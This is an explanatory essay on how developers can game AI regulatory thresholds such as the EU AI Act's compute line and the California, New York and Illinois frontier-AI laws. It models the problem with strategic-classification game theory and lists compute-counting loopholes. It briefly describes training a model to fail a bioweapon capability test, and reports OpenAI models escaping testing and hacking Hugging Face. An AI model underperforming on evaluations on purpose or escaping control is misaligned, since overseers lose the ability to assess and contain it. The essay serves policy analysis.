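# Designing AI safety thresholds that developers cannot easily game: what strategic classification theory says

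## What AI threshold rules are and how they can be gamed

Several governments now regulate advanced AI by setting a numerical threshold and placing duties on developers who exceed it. The best known threshold is in the European Union's AI Act and applies to training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps that computers perform while training a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. If training a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, takes more than 10^25 FLOP, regulators presume that the model carries "systemic risk". Its developer then has duties beyond those that apply to every provider of general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025).

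Suppose a developer plans a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Cutting the run by a tenth brings it to 0.99 × 10^25, just below the threshold, and greatly changes the developer's legal position. But the resulting model will be almost as capable as the one first planned, and could probably do the same harm.

Strategic classification, a branch of game theory and machine learning, studies responses of this kind. It analyzes classifiers (procedures that sort cases into groups) whose subjects see the rule and change their measured features to get a better outcome. Researchers developed it mainly for lending, hiring and admissions. Little published work applies it to AI law, so most links between its theorems and statutes are analogies, some stronger than others.

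A *threshold rule* imposes obligations when a measured quantity, called a *feature*, reaches a stated value. The feature can be training compute, a test score or a company's revenue. A model or developer is *covered* if the obligations apply to it and *exempt* if they do not, and the developer wants to be exempt. The rule can fail by leaving a dangerous model *wrongly exempt* or by making a harmless one *wrongly covered*.

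*Gaming* means changing a feature without changing the danger it stands for, while *real improvement* means changing the feature by making the model less dangerous. For example, a rule might use a test of how far a model can help someone build a biological weapon. A developer who removes the relevant virology from the training data, so that the model cannot help anyone, has lowered the score by real improvement. A developer who leaves the knowledge in place but teaches the model to fail the test's questions has gamed it. The distinction is less clear for compute. A developer who responds to the 10^25 line by training a much smaller and weaker model has made something less dangerous, which is presumably what the lawmakers want, but one who only cuts compute by a tenth has reduced the danger barely or not at all.

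### The lines in law

The EU's rule can also cover models below its compute threshold. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Annex XIII to the Act lists the criteria the Commission must weigh. The first are the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the quality or size of the data set, and training compute, as reproduced in *Annex 13* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The remaining criteria, as listed at artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the model's types of input and output, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of registered users. Another is its impact on the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least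 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model.

A developer above the line can contest the presumption, but it must show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. The Act therefore has a remedy, at least on paper, both for models wrongly exempted (designation) and for models wrongly covered (rebuttal). A developer that trims its training run to 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP avoids the automatic presumption, but its model could still be designated.

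In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus but left the 10^25 compute threshold unchanged. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks altered passages, and Article 51 has no such mark. That article requires the Commission to amend the threshold by secondary legislation when it no longer reflects the state of the art. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

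The US Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold anywhere, and that President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. Three states have since passed laws with almost identical thresholds.

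California's Senate Bill 53 came first, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces its definitions. A "frontier model" is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and a company that trains one is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Only large ones must also publish and follow a full safety framework.

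The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy both lines nearly word for word. Before it was amended, the New York act defined large developers by compute and allowed penalties of $10 million and then $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois, whose governor signed its law on 6 July 2026, is the only one of the three states to require yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

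The EU penalty figures in the table come from *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), and the state figures come from the statutes.

| Rule | Compute line | Revenue line | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | None | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | Applies; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
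| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |

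The revenue threshold matters because, in all three states, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue has legal duties but faces no such fine for neglecting them. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be necessary.

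The state penalties are small for large companies. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold, whereas under the EU rule a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. An American developer tempted to stay below the state thresholds would therefore probably want to avoid the work, delay and disclosure that come with being covered, much more than the fine.

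The state laws also lack the EU's two remedies: officials cannot designate a model below 10^26 operations, and developers above that threshold cannot argue for an exemption. A model trained with 0.99 × 10^26 operations is therefore exempt, however capable it is, until a legislature changes the definition. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) counts the choice of which companies to cover among the design decisions that California is making at this early stage.

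### Lines that companies draw, and lines drawn by use

Developers also set their own triggers, called capability thresholds, in published safety frameworks. A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon, and the company commits to safeguards once tests show that a model can do it. Major developers began setting these thresholds voluntarily, and the California law now requires large ones to do so. Their frameworks must describe how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. New York and Illinois adopted the same clause.

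In strategic classification, one party usually writes the rule and another responds to it. Here the developer chooses the feature, sets the threshold and may also run the test. A company can therefore game the rule while drafting it, by setting the threshold so high that none of its planned models will reach it. It can also rewrite the framework later if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework or making materially false statements about it, but the California law sets no minimum level for the thresholds.

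The EU adds a third type of trigger, based on what an AI system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The top level covers nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring. The ninth prohibition, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026. The second level covers high-risk uses, such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or assesses creditworthiness. The other two levels are limited risk and minimal or no risk.

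Under Article 6 of the Act, a system on the high-risk list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption. Under the 2026 amendments, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, some requirements may also no longer apply to AI systems that product-safety law already regulates, where that law gives equivalent protection. Triggers of this kind give a developer no number to lower, but it can change how it describes its system. A vendor might present software that ranks job applicants as a tool that only puts their files in order, and whoever checks the description must judge whether it is honest.

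### Why regulators measure a stand-in for danger

All of these rules rely on a proxy for the danger that lawmakers fear, because nobody can directly observe how dangerous a model is, least of all before it exists. Even after release, people learn what a model can do only gradually. *Recital 111* of the EU's AI Act says that a model's full range of capabilities may be better understood once it is on the market, and it calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations".

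*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the practical advantages of setting thresholds on compute rather than directly on danger. Training any model requires compute, and the amount used is a quantity rather than a judgement. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and others can verify it afterwards. Compute for leading models costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Compute also tracks performance. According to the scaling laws, which are relationships that researchers have measured across many models, a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its developer adds compute along with data and parameters.

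A model's abilities increase less smoothly with compute. According to the same article, early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and scores then rose abruptly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring and doubt that the models themselves changed suddenly. Either way, rule-makers face a similar difficulty, because no FLOP figure marks the point where a particular danger begins.

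The relationship between compute and capability also changes over time. The article cites estimates that better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that pace, a result that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 10^25 after two and a half years. The article concludes that a compute threshold should serve as a filter and a trigger for closer scrutiny, with some mechanism for updating it. That seems right, and it is closer to the EU's presumption than to the three states' fixed definitions.

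Developers can usually predict whether a model will meet a compute threshold, which helps honest developers comply but also makes the rule easier to game, and rule-makers cannot easily get the first effect without the second. Under *Recital 112*, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, a developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that a model will meet it. Lawmakers thought this reasonable because training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute in advance. But a developer who knows beforehand that a run will cross the threshold can instead plan one that stays below it. California's Department of Technology must also consider, in its yearly review, whether companies can tell before training if a definition will apply to them, and should favour definitions that make this easier.

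A model's compute total also depends on which activities are counted. There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and most estimates include only the final pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The EU also counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The state laws include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications but do not mention synthetic data. Two regulators could therefore calculate different totals for the same model, and a developer has reason to move work into activities that a rule leaves out.

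Gaming a threshold is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure becomes a worse guide once people have a reason to change it. Compute may have tracked danger reasonably well when developers chose how much to use for engineering reasons alone, but a law that burdens high compute gives them a reason to use less.

Under an AI threshold rule, the favourable outcome lies below the line, so developers manipulate downward to be exempt. This reverses the classic examples of strategic classification, in which people try to score above a cut-off to be accepted. For example, a loan applicant tries to raise her credit score, and a student takes a preparation course to gain admission.

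A loan applicant loses nothing by having a high credit score, but a developer wants a model that impresses customers and looks unremarkable to the regulator, and it cannot sell any real capability it gives up to stay below the threshold. This conflict discourages gaming some features more than others. Hardly any company would turn away sales to keep its revenue under $500 million, and the easier option of splitting the company in two fails because the state laws add up the revenues of affiliates. Compute is easier to game, since a developer can sometimes cut the counted total and keep most of the capability. A lender who expects applicants to inflate their scores raises the pass mark, while a regulator who expects developers to trim their compute has to consider a lower threshold.

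## Modelling the rule as a game and placing the line

A regulator who expects developers to trim their numbers has to decide how far below the intended threshold to set the published one. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, gave the field its standard model for questions of this kind. It is a game between a rule-maker, whom they call Jury, and a subject, whom they call Contestant. More exactly it is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees that move before choosing a reply. Applied to an AI threshold, the game has three steps:

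1. The regulator publishes a classifier *f*, which assigns +1 (exempt) or −1 (covered) to every set of features a model might show.
2. A developer whose model has true features *x* reads the rule. It may show different features *y* instead, at a manipulation cost *c(x, y)*.
3. The regulator applies the rule to the features shown.

The developer's payoff is the outcome minus the cost, *f(y) − c(x, y)*. Moving from covered (−1) to exempt (+1) is a gain of 2, so a developer whose model would be covered finds the lowest-cost features that the rule exempts and shows them if they cost less than 2. Otherwise it keeps its features as they are, as does a developer whose model is already exempt. This choice is the developer's *best response*, which Hardt and colleagues write as Δ(*x*).

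The regulator's payoff is its accuracy, Pr[*h(x) = f(Δ(x))*], the probability that the outcome matches *h(x)*, the outcome the model should receive. Since *h* depends on the original features, every change of features counts as gaming. If a developer made a dangerous model safe, which lowered the model's score, and the rule then exempted it, the exemption would still count as an error.

The *strategic optimum* is the rule with the highest accuracy once every developer has made its best response.

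### A worked example

Suppose that every AI model has a danger score, uniformly distributed from 0 to 100, so that each one-point band holds one model in a hundred. Obligations ought to apply from 60 upward. Exemption is worth $10 million to a developer, and hiding one point costs $1 million. (The figures are invented. In the units above, $10 million is the gain of 2.)

Publishing a line at 60, the obvious choice, wrongly exempts a tenth of all models, or a quarter of the dangerous ones. A developer whose model scores 66 pays just over $6 million to get below the line and gains $10 million by doing so. Hiding is profitable for every model scoring between 60 and 70, but at 70 it would cost the full $10 million.

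With a line at 50, developers still find it worthwhile to hide up to ten points, so the rule exempts models with true scores up to 60 and covers the rest. This classifies every model correctly, so a line at 50 is the strategic optimum. In general, the regulator divides the value of exemption by the cost of hiding one point to get the number of points worth hiding, then subtracts that number from the intended line.

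The subtraction does not always work. If exemption were worth $80 million, developers could afford to hide 80 points, and the corrected line would be at −20, but no model scores below zero. The best line would be just above zero. Any model scoring below 80 could still get under it, so half of the dangerous models would escape the rule. The strategic optimum is only the best rule for a given feature, and it can still perform poorly if changing that feature costs little relative to the value of exemption.

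### Rules with several features

A rule can also use several features, as the EU's Annex XIII does with compute, data, benchmark results and users. The regulator then has to decide which combinations to exempt, and how hard that is depends on the cost function.

The easy case is a *separable* cost, which splits into one part for the features shown and another for the true features: *c(x, y)* = max{0, *c₂(y) − c₁(x)*}. In the simplest kind, each set of features has its own cost, regardless of how the subject arrived there. Hardt and colleagues imagine a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success. For a family with 50 books, the cost of appearing to have 100 is the price of 50 more.

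Separable costs make the problem tractable because every subject who needs to move aims for the accepted features with the lowest *c₂*. Two rules with the same lowest *c₂* among their accepted features accept exactly the same subjects, even if the rules otherwise differ. The regulator therefore loses nothing by considering only rules of the form "exempt if *c₂(y)* is at least *t*", and only has to choose *t*. Given a sample of *m* correctly labelled cases, the algorithm tries at most *m* + 1 values of *t* and keeps the one with the fewest errors. With enough cases, its accuracy comes as close as desired to the strategic optimum.

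The most useful part of this result for rule design is the weight it gives each feature. If costs are linear, that weight is proportional to the cost of changing the feature, so a feature that developers can change at no cost gets no weight, however well it predicted danger before the rule existed.

Hardt and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for general costs, so no fast algorithm exists for it unless P = NP. In a population of |*X*| cases, even getting within 1/|*X*|^η of the strategic optimum is NP-hard for any constant η > 0. This remains true if the rule-maker knows the right answer for every case and if the cost is a metric, meaning that it is symmetric and a direct change never costs more than one made in steps. In the proof, every change costs either 1.5, which is less than the benefit of being accepted, or 2.5, which is more. Accepting any one point therefore lets in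 some of the other cases but not the rest, and picking the best set of points is as hard as 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a locally optimal rule, one that no single label change improves, is hard too. The natural way to look for one is to start with some rule and change one label at a time. The problem is PLS-hard, which places it among the local search problems that researchers believe have no fast solution.

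A subject who has several routes to acceptance and takes the one with the lowest cost falls between the two extremes. If each of *k* routes has a separable cost, the algorithm still works, but its running time grows exponentially with *k*. This should not be a problem for an AI regulator, who has a few features to weigh, perhaps a handful of routes to consider and far fewer models to assess than a bank has applicants. Finding out the cost of each route is harder than running the algorithm.

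### What the corrected line costs harmless developers

With the line at 50, no model is misclassified, but only because developers of harmless models game the rule. The developer of a harmless model that scores 57 has to spend about $7 million to get the exemption it deserves. Developers of harmless models that score between 50 and 60 spend $5 million each on average, or $50 million for every hundred models in the population. Developers of dangerous models hide nothing under this line, because hiding is no longer worth the cost to them.

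Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the *social burden* and define it as the average amount that subjects who deserve the good outcome would have to pay to obtain it, whether or not they choose to pay. In the example it is zero with a line at 60, and about $0.83 million per harmless model with a line at 50. They proved that any rule that is more accurate against gaming than the naive rule, which ignores gaming, also has a higher social burden. The proof assumes that looking worse is free and that looking better costs more the further a subject goes. The strategic optimum has the highest burden of all the rules worth considering, so Milli and colleagues argue that most institutions should choose a line somewhere between the naive rule and the strategic optimum.

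In the example, a line at 55 leaves 5% of all models wrongly exempt, half as many as a line at 60. Only developers of harmless models between 55 and 60 have to hide anything, at an average of $2.5 million per model, or $12.5 million per hundred models overall. Half of the correction therefore costs a quarter as much as the full correction. Each further point the line drops costs more than the one before, and the final point costs developers of harmless models about $10 million for each additional dangerous model it brings under the obligations.

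The state laws count damage above $1 billion as catastrophic. Covering one more dangerous model at a cost of $10 million is worthwhile only if the obligations cut the chance of a $1 billion loss by at least one percentage point. That is a lot to expect for a model that only just counts as dangerous, and the models that escape a line at 60 are the least dangerous of those that ought to be covered. Classing a model as dangerous or not is itself a simplification. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that "most risks vary continuously" while thresholds set discrete boundaries. On these figures, a line somewhat above 50 is easy to defend unless the obligations are very effective or the harm could be far larger than $1 billion.

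In this example, however, total spending on hiding is the same wherever the line is, because the developers of ten models in every hundred always find hiding worthwhile and spend an average of $5 million per model. Those models are all dangerous if the line is at 60 and all harmless if it is at 50. Moving the line therefore matters only if one cares, as Milli and colleagues do, about who has to spend the money.

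Second, a line at 50 classifies every model correctly only if harmless developers above the line hide points, which a regulator may want to forbid. If hiding points means misreporting them, an honest, harmless developer with a score of 55 will not do it and will be wrongly covered. If all harmless developers were honest, a line at 50 would wrongly cover 10% of all models, the same share that a line at 60 wrongly exempts. A correction for gaming is fair only where the gaming is lawful and ordinary, such as trimming a training run.

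### When hiding costs some developers less

So far every developer has paid the same price to hide a point. If half of them instead pay $0.5 million per point and the other half $2 million, with exemption still worth $10 million to everyone, low-cost developers can afford to hide 20 points and high-cost developers only five. A line at 40 would classify the low-cost group perfectly and a line at 55 the high-cost group, but the regulator has to publish one line for both.

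| Published line | Low-cost developers wrongly exempt | High-cost developers wrongly covered | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 45 | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 50 | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 55 | 7.5% | 0% | 7.5% |

Every line from 40 to 55 has the same total error. Raising the line by one point in this range lets another 0.5% of all models wrongly escape the rule and frees another 0.5% from a burden they should not bear. The choice of line within the range therefore affects only which error the regulator makes and who bears it. Outside the range the total error rises, for example to 12.5% of all models at 60.

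This is a special case of a result in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan, 2018), which studies two groups of candidates, one of which can change its features at lower cost, as wealthier students can with test preparation. However the rule-maker weighs the two errors, any line worth choosing will wrongly accept only members of the low-cost group and wrongly reject only members of the high-cost group. Hardt and colleagues proved that, with separable costs, one can come as close as desired to the strategic optimum, but that guarantee does not carry over to this setting. Hu and colleagues explain that different costs create errors that no single rule for both groups can remove.

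The exact tie depends on the example's simple assumptions that scores are uniformly distributed, the groups are the same size, the two errors carry equal penalties, and every point is equally hard to hide. If points instead become harder to hide as the displayed score falls, a result from Hu and colleagues implies that the strictest line (here 40) makes the fewest errors. If they become easier to hide, the most lenient line does. Unequal penalties also break the tie, so a regulator in the example who considers a wrongly exempt model even slightly worse than a wrongly covered one should set the line at 40.

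The burden on harmless developers is a reason to set a lenient line instead. With the line at 40, low-cost developers spend an average of $1.67 million per harmless model to look harmless enough, and high-cost developers spend $6.67 million. At 55, they spend about $0.10 million and $0.42 million. The gap is therefore $5 million at 40 and about $0.3 million at 55. Milli and colleagues proved that a gap of this kind never narrows as a rule gets stricter.

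Another way to place the line is to minimise the highest error rate of any group, as Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024) do in *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*. They give an efficient algorithm for separable costs and a small number of groups. In the example, this method puts the line at 47.5, where 7.5% of each group is misclassified. It suits lending or hiring better than AI safety because it treats the two kinds of error alike. When a low-cost developer's dangerous model escapes the rule, the developer gains and the public bears the harm.

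Hu and colleagues proved that when the rule-maker subsidises the high-cost group's manipulation, both groups can end up worse off, because the rule-maker responds with a stricter line. In the example, if the line starts at 55 and the regulator pays three quarters of the high-cost developers' expenses, every developer can hide a point for $0.5 million. The regulator then moves the line to 40, which now classifies all models correctly. But the developer of every harmless model between 40 and 60 pays more than before, even with the subsidy, and no developer gains. No government would pay firms to hide danger, but free advice for small firms on planning their training runs to stay below a compute line would have a similar effect.

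Which developers belong to the low-cost group probably differs from feature to feature. Large developers may belong to it because they have lawyers, spare engineers and a choice of training plans, and $2 million means less to them. But a large developer at the frontier may lose far more revenue than a small one by giving up a little capability, and the best-placed firm may simply be one whose planned run is already near the line.

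AI regulators could set a separate line for large firms. Hu and colleagues rule this out by requiring one rule for everybody, because the law often forbids lenders and employers to treat social groups differently, but large companies have no such protection. In the example, separate lines at 40 and 55 would remove all the errors. The three state laws already distinguish firms by revenue, although only the duties differ and the compute line is the same for all. Separate lines would help only to the extent that a firm's size tracks its cost of hiding.

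### Few developers, and developers who move first

The theory was built for lenders and schools, which judge thousands of people. By the formula in Hardt and colleagues' paper, it takes about 400,000 labelled cases to guarantee a result within ten percentage points of the strategic optimum with 95% confidence. Such bounds are cautious, and a lender could probably manage with far fewer. But observers expected only tens of models to exceed the EU's threshold, and no one has a reliable list of which are dangerous. An AI regulator therefore cannot learn where to place the line from data in this way and has to reason from costs, as in the example.

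Averages are also less informative when the population is small. Among 20 models drawn from the example, a line at 60 would wrongly exempt two on average, but about one time in eight it would exempt none, and about as often it would exempt four or more. Where a single model could do catastrophic damage, a rule's average accuracy is a poor measure of its worth. When there are few developers, they also watch each other. In the game, each developer has a fixed cost, but the revenue a real developer loses by trimming a model depends on whether its rivals trim theirs.

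The game's most serious misfit is its order of play, in which the regulator moves first and the developer can only respond. AI developers also try to shape the rule before it exists. In October 2026 a draft federal bill linked to the AI developer Anthropic became public, with a compute line of 10^25 and a revenue test of $500 million (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). The investor David Sacks objected that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*). Safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

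Developers sometimes press for stronger rules. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, after its models escaped testing and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

The running example, with its single cost of $1 million a point, shows who would pay to move the line. Suppose the regulator plans to put it at 50 and some developers lobby for 60. Developers of harmless models between 50 and 60 would save what they would otherwise spend on hiding, an average of $5 million each. Developers of dangerous models between 60 and 70 could now win an exemption by hiding, which would leave them $5 million better off on average after the cost of hiding. So half of the gain from lobbying goes to developers with a fair complaint and half to developers the rule is meant to catch,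 and both groups can make the same argument in public.

Developers of models above 70 gain nothing from the higher line, since either line covers their models. They might even prefer the lower line, which puts costs on smaller rivals. The compute line in the Anthropic draft is a tenth of the one in the state laws, and a company well above both has little to lose from the lower one. Proposing it is equally consistent with self-interest and with a sincere belief that smaller models can be dangerous, so a regulator cannot infer the motive from the number proposed.

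*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the order of play depends on how quickly each side adapts. If the rule-maker updates much faster than its subjects, the subjects become the leaders, because they choose their behaviour knowing how the rule will react. The paper's example is ride-sharing drivers who log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then return. In one standard setting, logistic regression, both sides do better when the subjects lead. A legislature that revises a threshold every few years is clearly the slower side, so the usual model, in which the rule-maker leads and its subjects respond, is a fair description once a law is in force.

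In that work, though, subjects lead by choosing their features, whereas lobbying changes the rule itself. There is no particular reason to expect a negotiated line to fall at the strategic optimum. The optimum is still a useful benchmark for judging how far bargaining has moved the line and who is worse off as a result.

### Costs that the regulator does not know

All of these calculations use the cost of hiding a point, which developers know much better than regulators do. Developers also have a reason to exaggerate it. A regulator who believes that hiding a point costs $2 million will set the line at 55. If the true cost is $1 million, 5% of all models will be wrongly exempt.

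*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies rule-makers who have to commit to a single rule without knowing the costs, and names public policy as a typical case. It shows that for any error in the assumed costs, however small, there is some population in which a rule that would be perfect under those costs does no better than guessing. In the running example, a line at 50 is perfect if a point costs $1 million. If the true cost is $0.5 million, models up to 70 escape, and if all the models scored between 60 and 70, the rule would misclassify every one of them.

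Such extreme cases are rare in real populations, and with uniform scores the same mistake produces an error of only 10%. But Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also found large losses in an ordinary case, with two bell-shaped groups and unlimited data, and in their illustrations the losses grew quickly with the number of features. This is one argument for keeping a threshold rule simple, since misjudging the cost does limited damage when the rule uses only one feature.

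Evidence from real data is more encouraging. Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They deliberately gave the algorithm a wrong cost function and varied the amount of gaming. It still beat a standard classifier that ignored gaming, even when there was little gaming. So a rough estimate of the cost function can be much better than none, although spammers editing reviews are very different from companies planning training runs.

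Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld point out that setting a strict line on the assumption that hiding costs little can also fail. Some manipulation helps the rule-maker, because a harmless subject on the wrong side of the line corrects the error by moving across it. Suppose the regulator knows only that lowering a model's score by one point costs between $0.5 million and $2 million, the same for everyone. The cautious line is 40. If the true cost is $2 million, developers of harmless models scoring from 45 to 60 cannot afford to get them under the line, and 15% of all models are wrongly covered.

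Their remedy is to list all the plausible costs and choose the rule whose worst error across the list is smallest. In this example, the line goes at 47.5, which misclassifies at most 7.5% of models whatever the true cost. A regulator who considers a wrongly exempt model three times as bad as a wrongly covered one would move the line to 43.75. Narrowing the range of plausible costs helps most. If the regulator could establish that a point costs between $0.8 million and $1.25 million, the best line would be 49.75 and the worst error would fall to 2.25%.

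## Listing what developers can change: the case of training compute

The examples so far gave each developer one way to hide a point, at one cost. In practice, a developer can usually lower a feature by several methods and will choose the least costly, so a regulator who wants to estimate manipulation costs must first list those methods. For each one, the list should record what the developer changes, what the change costs, whether it reduces the danger as well as the number, and what wording in the rule would prevent it. Researchers have already described many of these methods for training compute.

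### What developers have to count

A common estimate of a large language model's training compute is *C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would be just above. Developers can also estimate compute from hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed in use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, although they do not bind developers.

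As a general rule, developers must count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines then give examples on both sides:

| Developers should count | Developers may leave out |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and other purely diagnostic work |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data they discard | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
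| The earlier training of any existing models whose parameters they merge or build on | Training a "parent" model from which the new model learns by distillation |
| | Training reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

Synthetic data is training material that another model has produced. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. However, the wording does not exclude data that the developer published, so a developer could post its synthetic data online and stop counting the compute that produced it. The uncounted compute can be substantial. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, generating synthetic data for Microsoft's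 phi-4 model took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining it. The main drawback for the developer is that rivals can use the data too.

The guidelines also allow for error in the estimate, which must be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP may therefore have used up to 1.29 × 10^25. A deliberately low estimate would break the rule, but a developer with two honest estimation methods has a reason to report the lower result. The Commission could remove that reason by comparing the top of the error range with the threshold.

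### Training slightly less

The simplest way to get under a compute threshold is to shorten the training run. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is hard to game because, with a given design and training method, using less of it produces a less capable model. Their argument holds for large cuts in compute, but small cuts reduce capability very little.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, provide a way to measure how little performance a developer loses by using slightly less compute. Using data from a well-known scaling study, they calculate that 14.4% more compute lowers a model's prediction error by 2%, about the smallest change that stands out from random variation. By that estimate, a developer planning a run of 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP could cut it to 10^25 and barely notice the difference. Heim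 and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^25 run at roughly $7 million, so the cut would also save about $1 million.

By the same relationship, a tenfold cut in compute would raise the prediction error by about 40%, which would probably count as real improvement. Developers can make small cuts however compute is defined, so a regulator can only allow for them by setting the threshold lower.

### Fine-tuning an existing model

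Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on smaller and more specialised data. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a model using just under the threshold amount of compute, then trains it further on general data. Neither run exceeds the threshold alone, but together they do. President Biden's executive order did not specify whether the second run's compute counted towards the threshold.

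They propose counting fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one run or several. The figure comes from the 14.4% above, because less fine-tuning than that should not noticeably improve a model's general capabilities. They exclude smaller amounts because fine-tuning is usually cheap and harmless, and very common. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

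The EU and the three states have since gone further by counting a developer's fine-tuning with no minimum. That now looks like the better choice, because developers have found forms of training that improve a model far more than their compute would suggest. One is reasoning training, in which a model practises solving problems step by step. Epoch AI believes OpenAI built o1 by training GPT-4o further, using less than 10% of the compute that had gone into GPT-4o. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. Some of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering, and OpenAI has not published the compute figures. Even so, a 15% minimum would probably have excluded this training from the count.

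Even if a threshold counts reasoning training compute the same as pretraining compute, a developer could pretrain a smaller model, use more compute for reasoning training and reach the same ability in mathematics or programming with a lower total. A regulator could give reasoning training extra weight, but Epoch AI notes that researchers do not yet understand how much each type of compute contributes or how the types interact.

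### Distillation and other reuse

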